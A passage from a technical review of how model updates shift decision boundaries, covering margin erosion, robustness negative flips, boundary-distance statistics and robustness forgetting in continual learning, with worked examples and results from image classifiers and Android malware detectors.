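Flip rates depend only on which side of a boundary an input lies. Let φ(x) be the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and let R(x) be the input's margin. An update shortens the margin without flipping the prediction if φ(x) is positive both before and after the update and R_new(x) < R_old(x).

Many papers use "margin" for the lead φ, which is measured in logits rather than distance. Ricci and colleagues use it this way when they argue that adding classes narrows the margins of old ones. They reason that training spreads the classes' features as far apart as it can, so more classes leave less room for each. They illustrated this on CIFAR-10 with a network that had only two features. As the number of classes grew, the clusters of old classes moved towards and across their boundaries. However, two dimensions fill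 up quickly and ordinary networks have hundreds of features, so this illustration is a poor guide to how much room classes lose in ordinary networks.

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, call the fall in a lead between two versions "margin erosion" and bound it. They consider classifiers that score each class by comparing the input's features with a summary of the class, such as its average features. Suppose that moving the parameters from θ_old to θ changes no score by more than C‖θ − θ_old‖, for some constant C. In the worst case, the correct class's score falls by that amount and the strongest rival's rises by the same amount. The lead therefore falls by at most

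2C‖θ − θ_old‖.

If an update can change each score by at most 0.1, an input with a lead of 0.3 keeps its prediction. Li and colleagues assume that the bound on scores holds for every input, including perturbed copies. An image whose lead is at least 0.3 everywhere within the attacker's budget would therefore stay robust. But an image may have a lead of 0.3 when unaltered and only 0.05 at its weakest perturbed copy. The update could then change the prediction for that copy, though not for the unaltered image. A constant C estimated from ordinary images may also be too small for adversarial ones.

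Several updates can use up a margin together. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, works out the accounting for language models whose output layer stays fixed, so that all changes in the logits come from changes in the features. Let d be an input's distance from a particular boundary in feature space when the model has just learned it. Let hⱼ be the distance that update j moves its features towards that boundary, with a negative value for movement away. After t updates, the correct answer still beats that rival if

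h₁ + h₂ + … + hₜ < d.

Suppose the margin d is 1 and four updates contribute 0.4, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.4, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1, so the prediction changes at the fourth update. A flip rate would count the change only at that update, although the first three had already removed 0.7 of the margin. Updates can also undo one another's effects. In Wu's tests on general mathematics and code inputs, the squared net movement of the features over seven stages was 40–56% of the sum of the squared movements at each stage when training changed small add-on weight matrices. It was 15% when training changed only a memory table.

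Even training designed to lengthen margins shortens some of them. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran one step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images in two partly trained networks and calculated whether each image's margin was growing or shrinking. Among correctly classified images with margins below the usual budget of 8/255, the boundary was moving closer to 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the step used those images. This was one step of ordinary, single-stage training, so it shows that conflicting movements occur but does not measure the effect of a whole continual-learning update.

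Margins also shrink on average during ordinary training. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used the DeepFool attack to track margins on three image datasets. The average margin jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while test accuracy was still improving. Adversarial training greatly weakened the decline. A smaller average margin after an update may therefore reflect the additional training rather than the new classes. A fair comparison would need a control model trained for equally long without the new classes.

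### Robustness negative flips

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extend negative flips to attacked inputs. Let B(x) be the neighbourhood of x, meaning all valid inputs within the budget ε of it, including x itself. The robustness negative flip rate (RNFR) over m test inputs is

RNFR = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[old(x′) = yⱼ for every x′ in B(xⱼ), and new(x″) ≠ yⱼ for some x″ in B(xⱼ)].

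The new version counts as worse on an input if it makes even one error in a neighbourhood where the old version makes none. Because the two versions may have different weak points, Angioni and colleagues run a fresh attack on each instead of reusing the old adversarial examples.

In terms of distance, a robustness negative flip occurs when the old margin exceeds the budget and the new version either has a margin within the budget or misclassifies the unaltered input. With a budget of 8/255, a fall from 12/255 to 9/255 does not count, but a smaller fall from 9/255 to 7/255 does. The rate therefore depends on both the chosen budget and how far the boundary moved. In the three-class example, where a new class shortened the margin from 1 to 0.71 and then to 0.45, only the last step is a robustness negative flip for a budget of 0.5.

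An ordinary negative flip is not always a robustness negative flip. If the old version classified an image correctly but some attack could already cause an error, the image was not robust before the update. An image is both kinds of flip if it resisted every attack on the old version and the new version misclassifies it without any alteration. Angioni and colleagues found such images to be very rare in their experiments.

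The accounting for accuracy carries over to robust accuracy. If RPFR is the rate of robustness positive flips, the inputs on which some attack beat the old version but none beats the new one, then

fall in robust accuracy = RNFR − RPFR.

Researchers can only estimate these rates, because no practical attack searches the whole neighbourhood. If the attack misses a weakness in the old version, they may count an old vulnerability as new, which makes the measured rate too high. If it misses a weakness in the new version, they may fail to count a real robustness negative flip, which makes the rate too low.

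### Gaps

An update may also create a new weak point next to an old one. For a real example x of class y, the gap is the set of inputs within the budget that the old version classified correctly and the new version does not:

G(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, old(x′) = y, new(x′) ≠ y}.

Whenever there is a robustness negative flip, the gap contains at least one point. The old version was right throughout the neighbourhood, so any point the new version gets wrong must have changed from right to wrong. The gap can also contain points without a robustness negative flip, because the old version may already have been wrong elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

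A one-dimensional case makes the difference visible. Let the real example lie at 0 on a number line, and let the attacker move it by up to 1 in either direction:

| Old version is wrong | New version is wrong | Margin before and after | Gap | Robustness negative flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −1.5 | above 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | Yes |
| below −0.8 | above 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | No |
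| below −0.8 | above 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9 to 1 | No |
| below −1.5 | below −1.2 | 1.5, 1.2 | none | No |
| below −0.8 | below 0.2 | 0.8, none | −0.8 to 0.2 | No |

If the old version is wrong below −0.8, an attacker can already defeat it by moving left. An update that moves the error region to the points above 0.6 closes that route and opens another on the right. Robust accuracy does not change, because the example counts as a failure both before and after the update, and there is no robustness negative flip. If the new errors begin at 0.9 instead, the margin grows, but there is still a gap.

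A margin can also shrink without producing a gap if it still exceeds the budget, as when it falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The table's last case is an ordinary negative flip, in which the new version misclassifies the example without any change by the attacker.

Gaps are easier to demonstrate than robustness negative flips. A researcher can prove that a gap is not empty by running both versions on one nearby point that fools only the new version. To prove a robustness negative flip, the researcher must show that the old version was right at every point in the neighbourhood, and a failed attack does not prove this. Proving that a gap is empty is just as hard, because even if a particular adversarial example fools both versions, other points nearby may fool only the new one.

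### Replacing one robust model with another

Angioni and colleagues measured robustness negative flips with seven published CIFAR-10 models, all built to resist attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They ranked the models by robust accuracy, treated each ordered pair as an update, and compared the two models on 2,000 test images. They attacked the models with 50 steps of AutoPGD, a self-adjusting form of PGD. Even when a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips.

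For some of these updates, they also published the robust error, which is the share of images that the attack causes a model to misclassify. The accounting identity then gives the robustness positive flips. In the table, model 1 is the least robust and model 7 the most, and the figures are percentages of all test images:

| Update | Robust error, before and after | Robustness negative flips | Robustness positive flips |
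|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 to model 5 | 41.55, 40.65 | 6.30 | 7.20 |
| Model 1 to model 5 | 44.15, 40.65 | 5.40 | 8.90 |
| Model 5 to model 7 | 40.65, 36.70 | 4.95 | 8.90 |
| Model 1 to model 7 | 44.15, 36.70 | 3.25 | 10.70 |

Replacing model 3 with model 5 improved overall robust accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the attack's outcome changed on 13.5% of the images. The attack had failed against model 3 on 58.45% of the images, and it succeeded against model 5 on more than one in ten of those.

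These experiments show that robustness can improve on average and still disappear for particular images. They do not isolate the effect of training in stages, because the seven models came from different research projects, with different architectures and training methods, and none was trained starting from another. No pair differed only in its random starting weights, so the experiments provide no background rate comparable to the 5.2% that Yan and colleagues estimated for ordinary negative flips. Angioni and colleagues write that their problem is "not strictly connected to" continual learning, because their updates add no new tasks and may change the architecture. AutoPGD is also a weaker test than the full AutoAttack, so some images that seemed robust in the old model may already have been vulnerable.

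### Updating malware detectors in stages

Ghiani and colleagues did train models in stages, but they measured ordinary negative flips. Their detectors classify Android apps as malware or legitimate software. Each stage contained three months of apps, so the two classes stayed the same while the apps changed, as in domain-incremental learning. One dataset, ELSA, has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the other, TESSERACT, has about 237,000 from 2014 to 2018. After each update, the researchers compared the new version with its immediate predecessor on test apps from the current and earlier stages. For a small neural network, these were the average negative flip rates on malware, in per cent:

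| Training method | ELSA | TESSERACT |
|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| Penalty on weight change (EWC) | 3.38 | 2.93 |
| Replay, 200 stored apps | 2.76 | 2.28 |
| Distillation | 1.48 | 1.87 |
| All apps so far | 1.16 | 0.54 |

The version with access to all apps serves as a control because it also continued from the previous weights. It had roughly a third as many flips as training on new apps alone on ELSA, and less than a fifth as many on TESSERACT. Most of the flips from training on new apps alone therefore seem to come from the missing data. The small differences between EWC and training without any remedy are well within the reported variation. Flips on legitimate apps were much rarer, at under 0.5% for every method.

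Ghiani and colleagues summarise their result as updated detectors missing up to 3–6% of the malware they previously detected. The upper end comes from linear classifiers on ELSA, which reached 6.44% with one continual-learning method and 2.1–2.4% even when trained on all the data. A deeper network trained only on new apps reached 7.08%. However, their formula divides by all the samples evaluated, including malware the old version had missed. If the old version detected 84% of the malware, a flip rate of 3.4% means about 4% of the previously detected malware now escapes.

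They also trained a network to distinguish 100 malware families, adding ten families at each of ten stages. Average negative flip rates ranged from about 5% to 19% for the continual-learning methods, compared with 1.5% for training on all the data. A flip here means that the model assigned a sample to the wrong family, not necessarily that it mistook malware for legitimate software. With replay, average forgetting was 22.7%, but the average negative flip rate was only 7.7%. Forgetting cannot exceed the negative flip rate for a single update. Average forgetting can be higher than the average flip rate because forgetting is measured against the best earlier version and can build up over several updates, while each flip rate covers only the latest update.

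All of these tests used unperturbed apps, so we cannot tell from the flip rates whether the surviving detections have shorter margins or whether gaps have opened around them. Ghiani and colleagues argue that old malware still matters because its authors reuse or slightly modify it. Antivirus programs often recognise exact copies by their signatures, whatever the learned detector predicts. The detector therefore matters most for modified copies, which it may no longer catch even if it still catches the original.

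## Measuring how far a boundary has moved

A boundary in pixel space is too complicated to map completely, so researchers measure its movement at selected places or infer it from other changes in the model. The most direct method compares the margins of the same test images before and after an update. Other methods measure the distance to the boundary in one direction, the similarity of the weights and features, or the steepness of the model's outputs around an image. Most of these measures can stay constant while margins shrink.

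### Margins before and after an update

Researchers can estimate a margin with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, such as DeepFool or FAB. PGD uses a fixed perturbation budget, but they can repeat it with different budgets to find the smallest one that succeeds. Running the attack on every test image of a class, against both the old and new versions of the model, gives two lists of margins. Keeping the classes separate makes sense because an update may affect only the old classes that most resemble the new ones.

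Suppose five images of one class have these margins:

| Version | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| New | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The mean has not changed, but for an attacker with a budget of 0.45, robust accuracy has fallen from 5/5 to 3/5.

Two statistics register the change. Let F_old(t) and F_new(t) be the shares of old and new margins that are no larger than t. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) describes as a general measure of difference between two distributions, is the largest vertical gap between these curves:

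D = maxₜ |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|.

Here the largest gap lies between 0.4 and 0.5, where F_old is 0 and F_new is 2/5, so D is 0.4. The Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the margins have to change to turn one list into the other, using the cheapest matching. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting both and averaging the absolute differences:

W = (0.3 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.2.

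If the margins are exact and misclassified images are given a margin of zero, robust accuracy at budget ε is 1 − F(ε). The KS statistic is then the largest change in robust accuracy at any budget, and the Wasserstein distance is the area between the old and new curves of robust accuracy against budget. The change in the mean margin is the same area with losses counted as negative. In the example, a loss of 0.1 at small budgets cancels a gain of 0.1 at large ones.

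The KS statistic doesn't measure how far margins fall once they have passed the widest gap. If the two shortest new margins were 0.01 and 0.02, D would still be 0.4, while W would rise to about 0.31. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, includes changes that don't matter to the attacker. Image 5 contributes the most to W, but it was already far outside a budget of 0.45 and has moved farther out. Neither statistic shows whether margins grew or shrank, because swapping the old and new lists leaves both unchanged.

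D and W also don't depend on which image has which margin. Suppose the new margins of images 1 to 5 were 1.6, 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. D and W would be the same as before, but the average change per image would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the two vulnerable images would be the ones that used to have the longest margins. Researchers should therefore also report the change for each image.

A study needs a consistent rule for handling misclassified images. If it drops them, an update can seem to lengthen margins just by pushing the images with the shortest margins over the boundary. For example, removing images 1 and 2 from the old list raises its mean from 0.8 to 0.97. One solution is to give each misclassified image a negative margin, equal in size to its distance from the region of its correct class.

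Five images are too few to rule out chance. If two samples of five come from the same continuous distribution, D is 0.4 or more about 87% of the time, and only a value of 1, which means the lists do not overlap, is significant at the 5% level. With 25 images in each list, a D of 0.4 would be significant. These figures assume independent samples, but here both lists contain the same images. An image with a long margin before the update usually has a fairly long one afterwards, so the standard test tends to miss real changes.

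A paired test avoids this problem. *BRIDGE* (2026), in a review of ways to compare classifiers, explains that McNemar's test compares the predictions of two trained models on the same observations. Applied to robustness, the test compares the number of images that became vulnerable with the number that became robust. In the example, two became vulnerable and none became robust, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Significance at the 5% level would require at least six changes, even if all were in the same direction.

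### Early measurements of moving boundaries

In 2020, Mickisch and colleagues tracked 1,000 randomly chosen images and found that margins shrink during ordinary training. They published graphs for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), but left the CIFAR-10 results for a later version. On the digits, one network's error soon fell almost to zero, but its boundary kept moving slightly closer to the images. Accuracy barely changed while the boundary moved, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the movement.

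Mickisch and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for the shrinking margins. The same networks kept much longer margins under adversarial training, which suggests they were not too small to be both accurate and robust. Margins also shrank in periods when test error was still falling, which is evidence against overfitting as the cause.

They did find that misclassified images lay closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. They suggest that the loss pulls the boundary towards these errors. When the boundary passes one of these images, it joins the correctly classified group with a margin close to zero and lowers the group's average. These additions explained only part of the decline, since the margins of correctly classified images also seemed to fall more generally.

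### Why measured margins can mislead

Every margin estimate from an attack, including DeepFool, is only an upper bound on the true margin, and the error can differ between model versions. If the true margin is 0.5 both before and after an update, but the attack finds 0.5 the first time and 0.8 the second, the margin will seem to have improved even though it hasn't changed.

Masked gradients can cause errors of this kind across a whole test set. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) describes gradient masking as a defence that leaves the boundaries roughly where they were but damages the gradients that attackers use to find them. An update that makes the model extremely confident can accidentally have the same effect, which increases the estimated margin.

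Running several attacks on both versions, including one that uses no gradients, and keeping the shortest successful perturbation for each image can give a tighter upper bound on the margin. It also helps to try each version's adversarial examples on the other, because any that succeed give another upper bound. Mickisch and colleagues suggest formal verification, which can give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. If the old version's lower bound is greater than the new version's upper bound, the margin has certainly shrunk.

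### Distance in a chosen direction

Tramèr and colleagues compared the boundaries of different models by moving in a straight line from an image until the prediction changed. For a model f, an image x and a direction d of length 1, the distance is

MinDist(f, x, d) = the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + t·d) ≠ f(x).

The distance between the boundaries of two models f₁ and f₂ in that direction is

InterDist = |MinDist(f₁, x, d) − MinDist(f₂, x, d)|.

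They searched in three directions: toward the nearest test image of another class, toward an adversarial example made against the first model, and toward a random input that the first model put in a different class. They moved along each line in steps of 0.05 in the L2 norm and averaged the results over the test set.

In a test on MNIST, the average distance from the images to an undefended network's boundary was 1.64 in the adversarial direction. Along the same direction, the average distance from that boundary to another model's was 0.32 when the second model was undefended and 0.63 when it was adversarially trained. The distance between boundaries was therefore larger with the defended model, but still much smaller than the distance from the images to the first boundary. Because the distances between boundaries are absolute values, the 0.63 average does not show how often the defended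 model's boundary was farther from the image than the first boundary, rather than closer.

For an update, f₁ would be the old version and f₂ the new one, and it would be better to keep the sign. Even then, the result depends on the direction in which distance is measured. In the earlier linear example, the first version has class A with weights (1, 0) and class B with weights (−1, 0). The shortest way out of class A from the input (1, 0) is straight towards B, a distance of 1. Adding class C with weights (0, 1) cuts the margin to 0.71, but the distance in the old direction is still 1 because the new boundary with C crosses that line at the same point as the old boundary with B. The measured movement is therefore zero. Running a new attack on each version avoids this problem, but the two distances are then measured in different directions.

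Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, estimates the signed movement without a search. The paper concerns quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but its formulas apply to any two versions. Let g(x) be the lead of one class over another. The estimated distance from x to their boundary is |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖, as in DeepFool, and the estimated displacement of the boundary is

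displacement ≈ −(g_new(x) − g_old(x)) / ‖∇g_old(x)‖.

For an input in the first class, a positive value means the boundary has come closer. The formula assumes the slope of the lead stays the same. When C's weights double from (0, 1) to (0, 2), A's lead at (1, 0) stays at 1, so the estimated displacement is zero, even though the margin falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Kiselev therefore also compares the directions of the two gradients. Here the cosine between them is 0.95, a rotation of about 18 degrees.

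Another of Kiselev's measures covers larger areas. It lays a grid over a two-dimensional slice of the input space and, for each version of the model, marks the cells in which the prediction changes. The Jaccard distance is the fraction of marked cells that are marked in only one version. In an experiment with small images of digits, storing the weights in 8 bits left every test prediction unchanged but produced a Jaccard distance of 0.428. At 4 bits the distance was 0.970, while accuracy was still 97.33%.

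These values can exaggerate the movement. If a boundary one cell wide shifts by one cell, it has no cells in common with its old position, so the distance is 1 however fine the grid is. Kiselev recommends reading the distance together with the share of grid points whose prediction changed. A slice also has only two dimensions, compared with 3,072 for a small colour photograph, so an attacker can use many directions that the slice doesn't cover.

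### Similarity of weights and features

The easiest comparison uses no attack at all. If θ_old and θ_new are the parameters of the two versions, written as long vectors, their cosine similarity is

cos(θ_old, θ_new) = θ_old·θ_new / (‖θ_old‖ ‖θ_new‖).

This measure treats every parameter the same, whatever its effect on the boundary. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, and only 512 of them are a given class's weights in the last layer, so that class's boundaries could move a long way with little effect on the cosine. Conversely, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer may lower the cosine a great deal without changing any prediction.

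Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares features instead. Both versions process the same images, and the researcher subtracts the average feature vector in each. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of the resulting features of images i and j in the old version, and Lᵢⱼ the corresponding product in the new one. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the images have the same relations to each other in both versions, apart from overall scale. CKA is useful for comparing models whose individual neurons do not correspond, because rotating all the features together has no effect on it.

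CKA does not change when the features are rotated, which is a drawback for measuring boundary shift. Suppose an update rotates every feature vector by 90 degrees but leaves the weights of A, B and C unchanged. CKA is still 1, but an input with the features (1, 0) now has the features (0, 1), and the classifier assigns it to C instead of A. CKA also depends on the images chosen. Kim and Lee computed it on images from the first stage, which every later version had learned at some point, so their values are weak evidence of how the features of perturbed images have changed.

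Both measures are symmetric, so they cannot show which version is easier to attack. Kim and Lee point this out because their adversarial examples transferred better from an earlier version to a later one than the other way around, which similarity alone cannot explain.

### Steepness and curvature

Kim and Lee also measured how quickly the loss changes when an image changes. For N test images, the average steepness of version t is

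Lₜ = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ L(θₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂.

They call this a local Lipschitz constant, and a larger value means that a small perturbation can raise the loss more. But the steepness of the loss also depends on the model's confidence. With only A and B in the linear example, the gradient at (1, 0) has length 0.24. Multiplying all the weights by 5 leaves the boundary in place but reduces this length to about 0.0005, because the model now gives its answer a probability of almost 1. So a fall in steepness after an update may reflect greater confidence rather than a larger margin.

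Their second measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. It measures curvature as the weights change, whereas an attacker changes the image. For a linear last layer without constants, the value for one image works out as

‖h‖² × the largest eigenvalue of (diag(p) − ppᵀ),

where h is the image's feature vector, p the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The formula contains nothing about how the features react to a change in the pixels.

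Rescaling the weights can also change this kind of curvature. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports a largest eigenvalue of 1,990 for one adversarially trained network. Scaling the weights up reduced it to 505 and scaling them down raised it to 7,936, with no effect on robustness. The largest eigenvalue also did not correlate with robustness across the models in that study.

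The measures can behave very differently, as the linear example shows. The values below are for the input (1, 0), except the cosine and CKA, which compare each version with the first. The features are fixed, and the cosine covers only the weights of A and B, which every version has.

| Measure | A and B only | C = (0, 1) added | C doubled to (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
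| Distance in the first version's weakest direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity of weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Steepness of the loss | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the last-layer Hessian | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The steepness of the loss is the only other measure that changes at both updates, as the margin does. It would also fail if the update made the model much more confident.

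Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, measure changes in the slope and curvature around images directly. Let fᵢ be the version right after stage i and f_T the final version. For the test images Dᵢ of each earlier stage, they compute

gradient forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ E_{x in Dᵢ} ‖∇f_T(x) − ∇fᵢ(x)‖₂,

Hessian forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σᵢ E_{x in Dᵢ} ‖H_T(x) − Hᵢ(x)‖_F,

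where the sums run over the first T − 1 stages, the derivatives are with respect to the image, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The reasoning comes from a Taylor approximation of the output after a small perturbation δ:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ.

If two versions of a model have the same gradient and Hessian at an image, a small perturbation changes their outputs by about the same amount. Adversarial training tends to make the loss flat around training images. Cho and colleagues use the two scores to check whether later stages destroy this flatness.

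The scores leave out the first term of the approximation, f(x). If an update adds 0.5 to the logit of C = (0, 1) at every input, the gradients and Hessians of the logits do not change, so both scores are zero. But A's lead at (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.5, and the margin falls from 0.71 to 0.35. A high score does not necessarily mean the new version is less robust either, because the scores count any change in slope, including one that makes the new version flatter and more robust.

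Hessian forgetting also takes a lot of computation over many images, because a single Hessian for a photograph with 3,072 values has about 9.4 million entries. In networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, each logit is a piecewise linear function of the pixels, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere. For these networks, the score is informative only when computed on a curved function, such as the loss or the predicted probabilities.

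### Estimating drift without the old images

All the measures so far need test images from the old classes. A learner that isn't allowed to keep any of these images can store each old class's prototype, the average of its features, but has to estimate how far the class has drifted from it.

In *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024) estimate this drift by altering new images to stand in for old ones. For each old class, they take the 100 new images whose features in the old version lie closest to the class's prototype. They alter the pixels in three gradient steps to bring the features closer still, then keep only the images whose nearest prototype in the old version is now that of the old class. They run these images through both the old and the new version and average the change in feature vectors across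 the images. This average is the estimated drift, which they add to the old prototype to get the new one.

Suppose two classes have prototypes at 0 and 2 in a one-dimensional feature space, so the nearest-prototype rule puts the boundary at 1. An update then moves the first class's images by 0.4 towards the second class. An image at the centre of the first class is now 0.6 from the boundary instead of 1. Correcting the first prototype to 0.4 moves the boundary to 1.2 and increases the distance to 0.8.

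Goswami and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 in five stages and compared their drift estimates with the true drift, which they computed from the old images. The average cosine similarity was about 0.9 at first and fell to 0.7 in later stages, as the network moved farther from its earlier state. SDC, an older method that averages the drift of unaltered new images, averaged around 0.15, with negative values for some classes.

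A cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true drift still leaves a considerable error. If the estimate has the right length, its distance from the true drift, as a share of the true drift's length, is √(2(1 − cos)). This is about 45% for a cosine of 0.9 and 77% for 0.7. For 0.15 it is 130%, which is worse than the 100% error from assuming no drift.

The method tracks only the centre of each class, whereas adversarial vulnerability depends on individual images and the inputs close to them. A class could spread towards a boundary while its centre stayed in place. The altered images are also not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because Goswami and colleagues set no perturbation budget and only keep the pixels within their valid range.

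### Separating a shift from chance

Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds have different boundaries. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) measures this difference by sampling 2,500 points in the plane through three random CIFAR-10 training images. Its reproducibility score is the share of points to which two models assign the same class, averaged over 500 planes. With ordinary gradient descent, two runs of ResNet-18 agreed on 83.74% of the points, and two runs of a small vision transformer agreed on 75.13%.

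Two ResNet-18 runs disagreed on about 16% of the points on planes between training images, although each classified about 95% of test images correctly. If an old and a new version of a model also disagreed on 16%, that would not be evidence that the new classes had any effect. This measure is also limited because it counts points instead of measuring distances, and because those planes generally do not contain the directions an attacker would choose.

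The right baseline depends on how the new version came about. Continual learning starts from the old version's weights, which should make two versions more alike than two networks trained from scratch. Repeating the same update from the same old version, with only the random choices changed, gives a closer estimate of chance. Other comparisons separate the possible causes of a shift:

| Models compared on the old classes | What the difference reflects |
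|---|---|
| Two runs of the same update, with different seeds | Chance during the update |
| Old version, and the old version after more training on the old classes | Additional training |
| Full retraining on the old classes, and full retraining on all classes | The new classes |
| Updated version, and full retraining on all classes | Training in stages, with most old data missing |

The last comparison is the most important for continual learning. Adding classes can shorten old margins even when the model has all the data, so only the shortening beyond that seen in a fully retrained model can be attributed to training in stages. Each comparison needs several seeds, and the models should have a similar amount of training. McNemar's test on one pair of models cannot replace these repetitions. *BRIDGE* distinguishes between comparing two trained models and comparing two training procedures;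 the latter requires repeating the training on several splits of the data.

Testing every class separately also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, testing 100 unchanged classes gives five on average. In the standard ten-stage version of Split-CIFAR100, testing all the old classes after each of the nine updates takes 450 tests, which would give about 22 false alarms if no class had changed. The Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, but it also makes real shifts harder to detect. With 100 images per class and version, the KS statistic must reach about 0.20 to be significant in a single test and about 0.29 after correction for 100 tests, so smaller shifts in single classes would go unnoticed.

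Repeating a test as data accumulate has a similar effect. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applied the KS test again each time a new batch of data arrived. For two of three models, this raised the false-alarm rate to 8.3%, above the intended 5%. The paper's proposed sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, kept the rate at or below 4.2%.

Recent studies use two-sample tests to monitor classifiers, but mostly to detect changes in the data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the KS test to compare a classifier's scores on recent inputs with those from a fixed reference set. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of queries contains adversarial examples by comparing the queries' features with those of clean images. It then shuffles the two groups many times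 to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce. Harmless changes in the inputs can also trigger this test. Both methods keep the model fixed, so measuring boundary shift requires a different test that compares versions of the model on the same inputs.

Tests on the inputs alone can't replace measuring the boundary. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), KS tests with 1,000 samples detected none of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10, because the perturbations hardly altered the overall distribution of pixel values.

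*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) is the closest recent work to a test for boundary change. Usama and Qadir require the developer of a language model to declare, before training, which inputs an update is meant to affect. They then run the old and new versions on other inputs and count the decisions that changed, which they can do without knowing the correct answers. For one model trained further on medical questions, 9.9% of the decisions outside the declared area changed, although accuracy on those inputs rose by 1.1 points. They also ran the unchanged model twice with its inputs grouped differently, to measure how many decisions change from numerical noise alone.

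Usama and Qadir connect changed decisions to margins only through a bound on scores, much like the one by Li and colleagues. Their test counts only changed decisions on unperturbed inputs, so an update that halved every margin without changing any decision would pass.

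## Loss of adversarial robustness on earlier classes

Robustness forgetting is the fall in robust accuracy on earlier classes after later training stages. Most networks have almost no adversarial robustness unless they are trained for it, so a continual learner that fails under attack on its old classes may never have been robust on them. Measuring robustness forgetting requires a model that was robust to begin with, and a second model trained on all the classes at once for comparison.

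### Undefended models have almost nothing to lose

Khan, Zaidi and Shah (2022), in *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked continual learners in the task-, domain- and class-incremental settings. Their attacks could cause errors on any class, whether the model had just learned it or learned it several stages earlier. A successful attack on an old class is therefore weak evidence that later training made the class less robust.

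Mi and colleagues provide the necessary control. They trained networks on Split-CIFAR10 in five stages and on all ten classes at once (joint training), with and without adversarial training. They then attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. These are the percentages of test images from all ten classes that the final models classified correctly:

| Training data | Ordinary training: unaltered | Ordinary training: attacked | Adversarial training: unaltered | Adversarial training: attacked |
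|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes at once | 91.81 | 0.00 | 79.33 | 50.93 |
| Stages, no replay | 19.66 | 5.17 | 19.34 | 15.65 |
| Stages, 200 stored images | 48.80 | 0.27 | 28.18 | 17.86 |
| Stages, 5,120 stored images | 83.34 | 0.08 | 61.88 | 27.28 |

Without a defence, the jointly trained model had no robust accuracy and the replay learners had almost none, so training in stages cannot be why the replay learners failed.

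The undefended learner with 200 stored images ended with 0.27% robust accuracy, but its robust accuracy on earlier stages had fallen 12.60 points from its best values, so it must once have reached about 13% on them. That higher accuracy could have come from real resistance to the attack, or PGD may have failed because the model was very confident.

Adversarial training gives a model robustness that it can later lose. The joint model correctly classified 50.93% of attacked images, 33 percentage points more than the learner with 200 stored images and 24 points more than the one with 5,120. These differences reflect training in stages without most of the old data.

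The larger buffer raised accuracy on unaltered images by 33.7 points but robust accuracy by only 9.4. Of the images that the joint model classified correctly when unaltered, it still classified 64% correctly under attack. The share was 44% for the learner with 5,120 stored images and 63% for the learner with 200, but that learner had forgotten most of the old classes, so many of its correct answers must have come from the newest stage.

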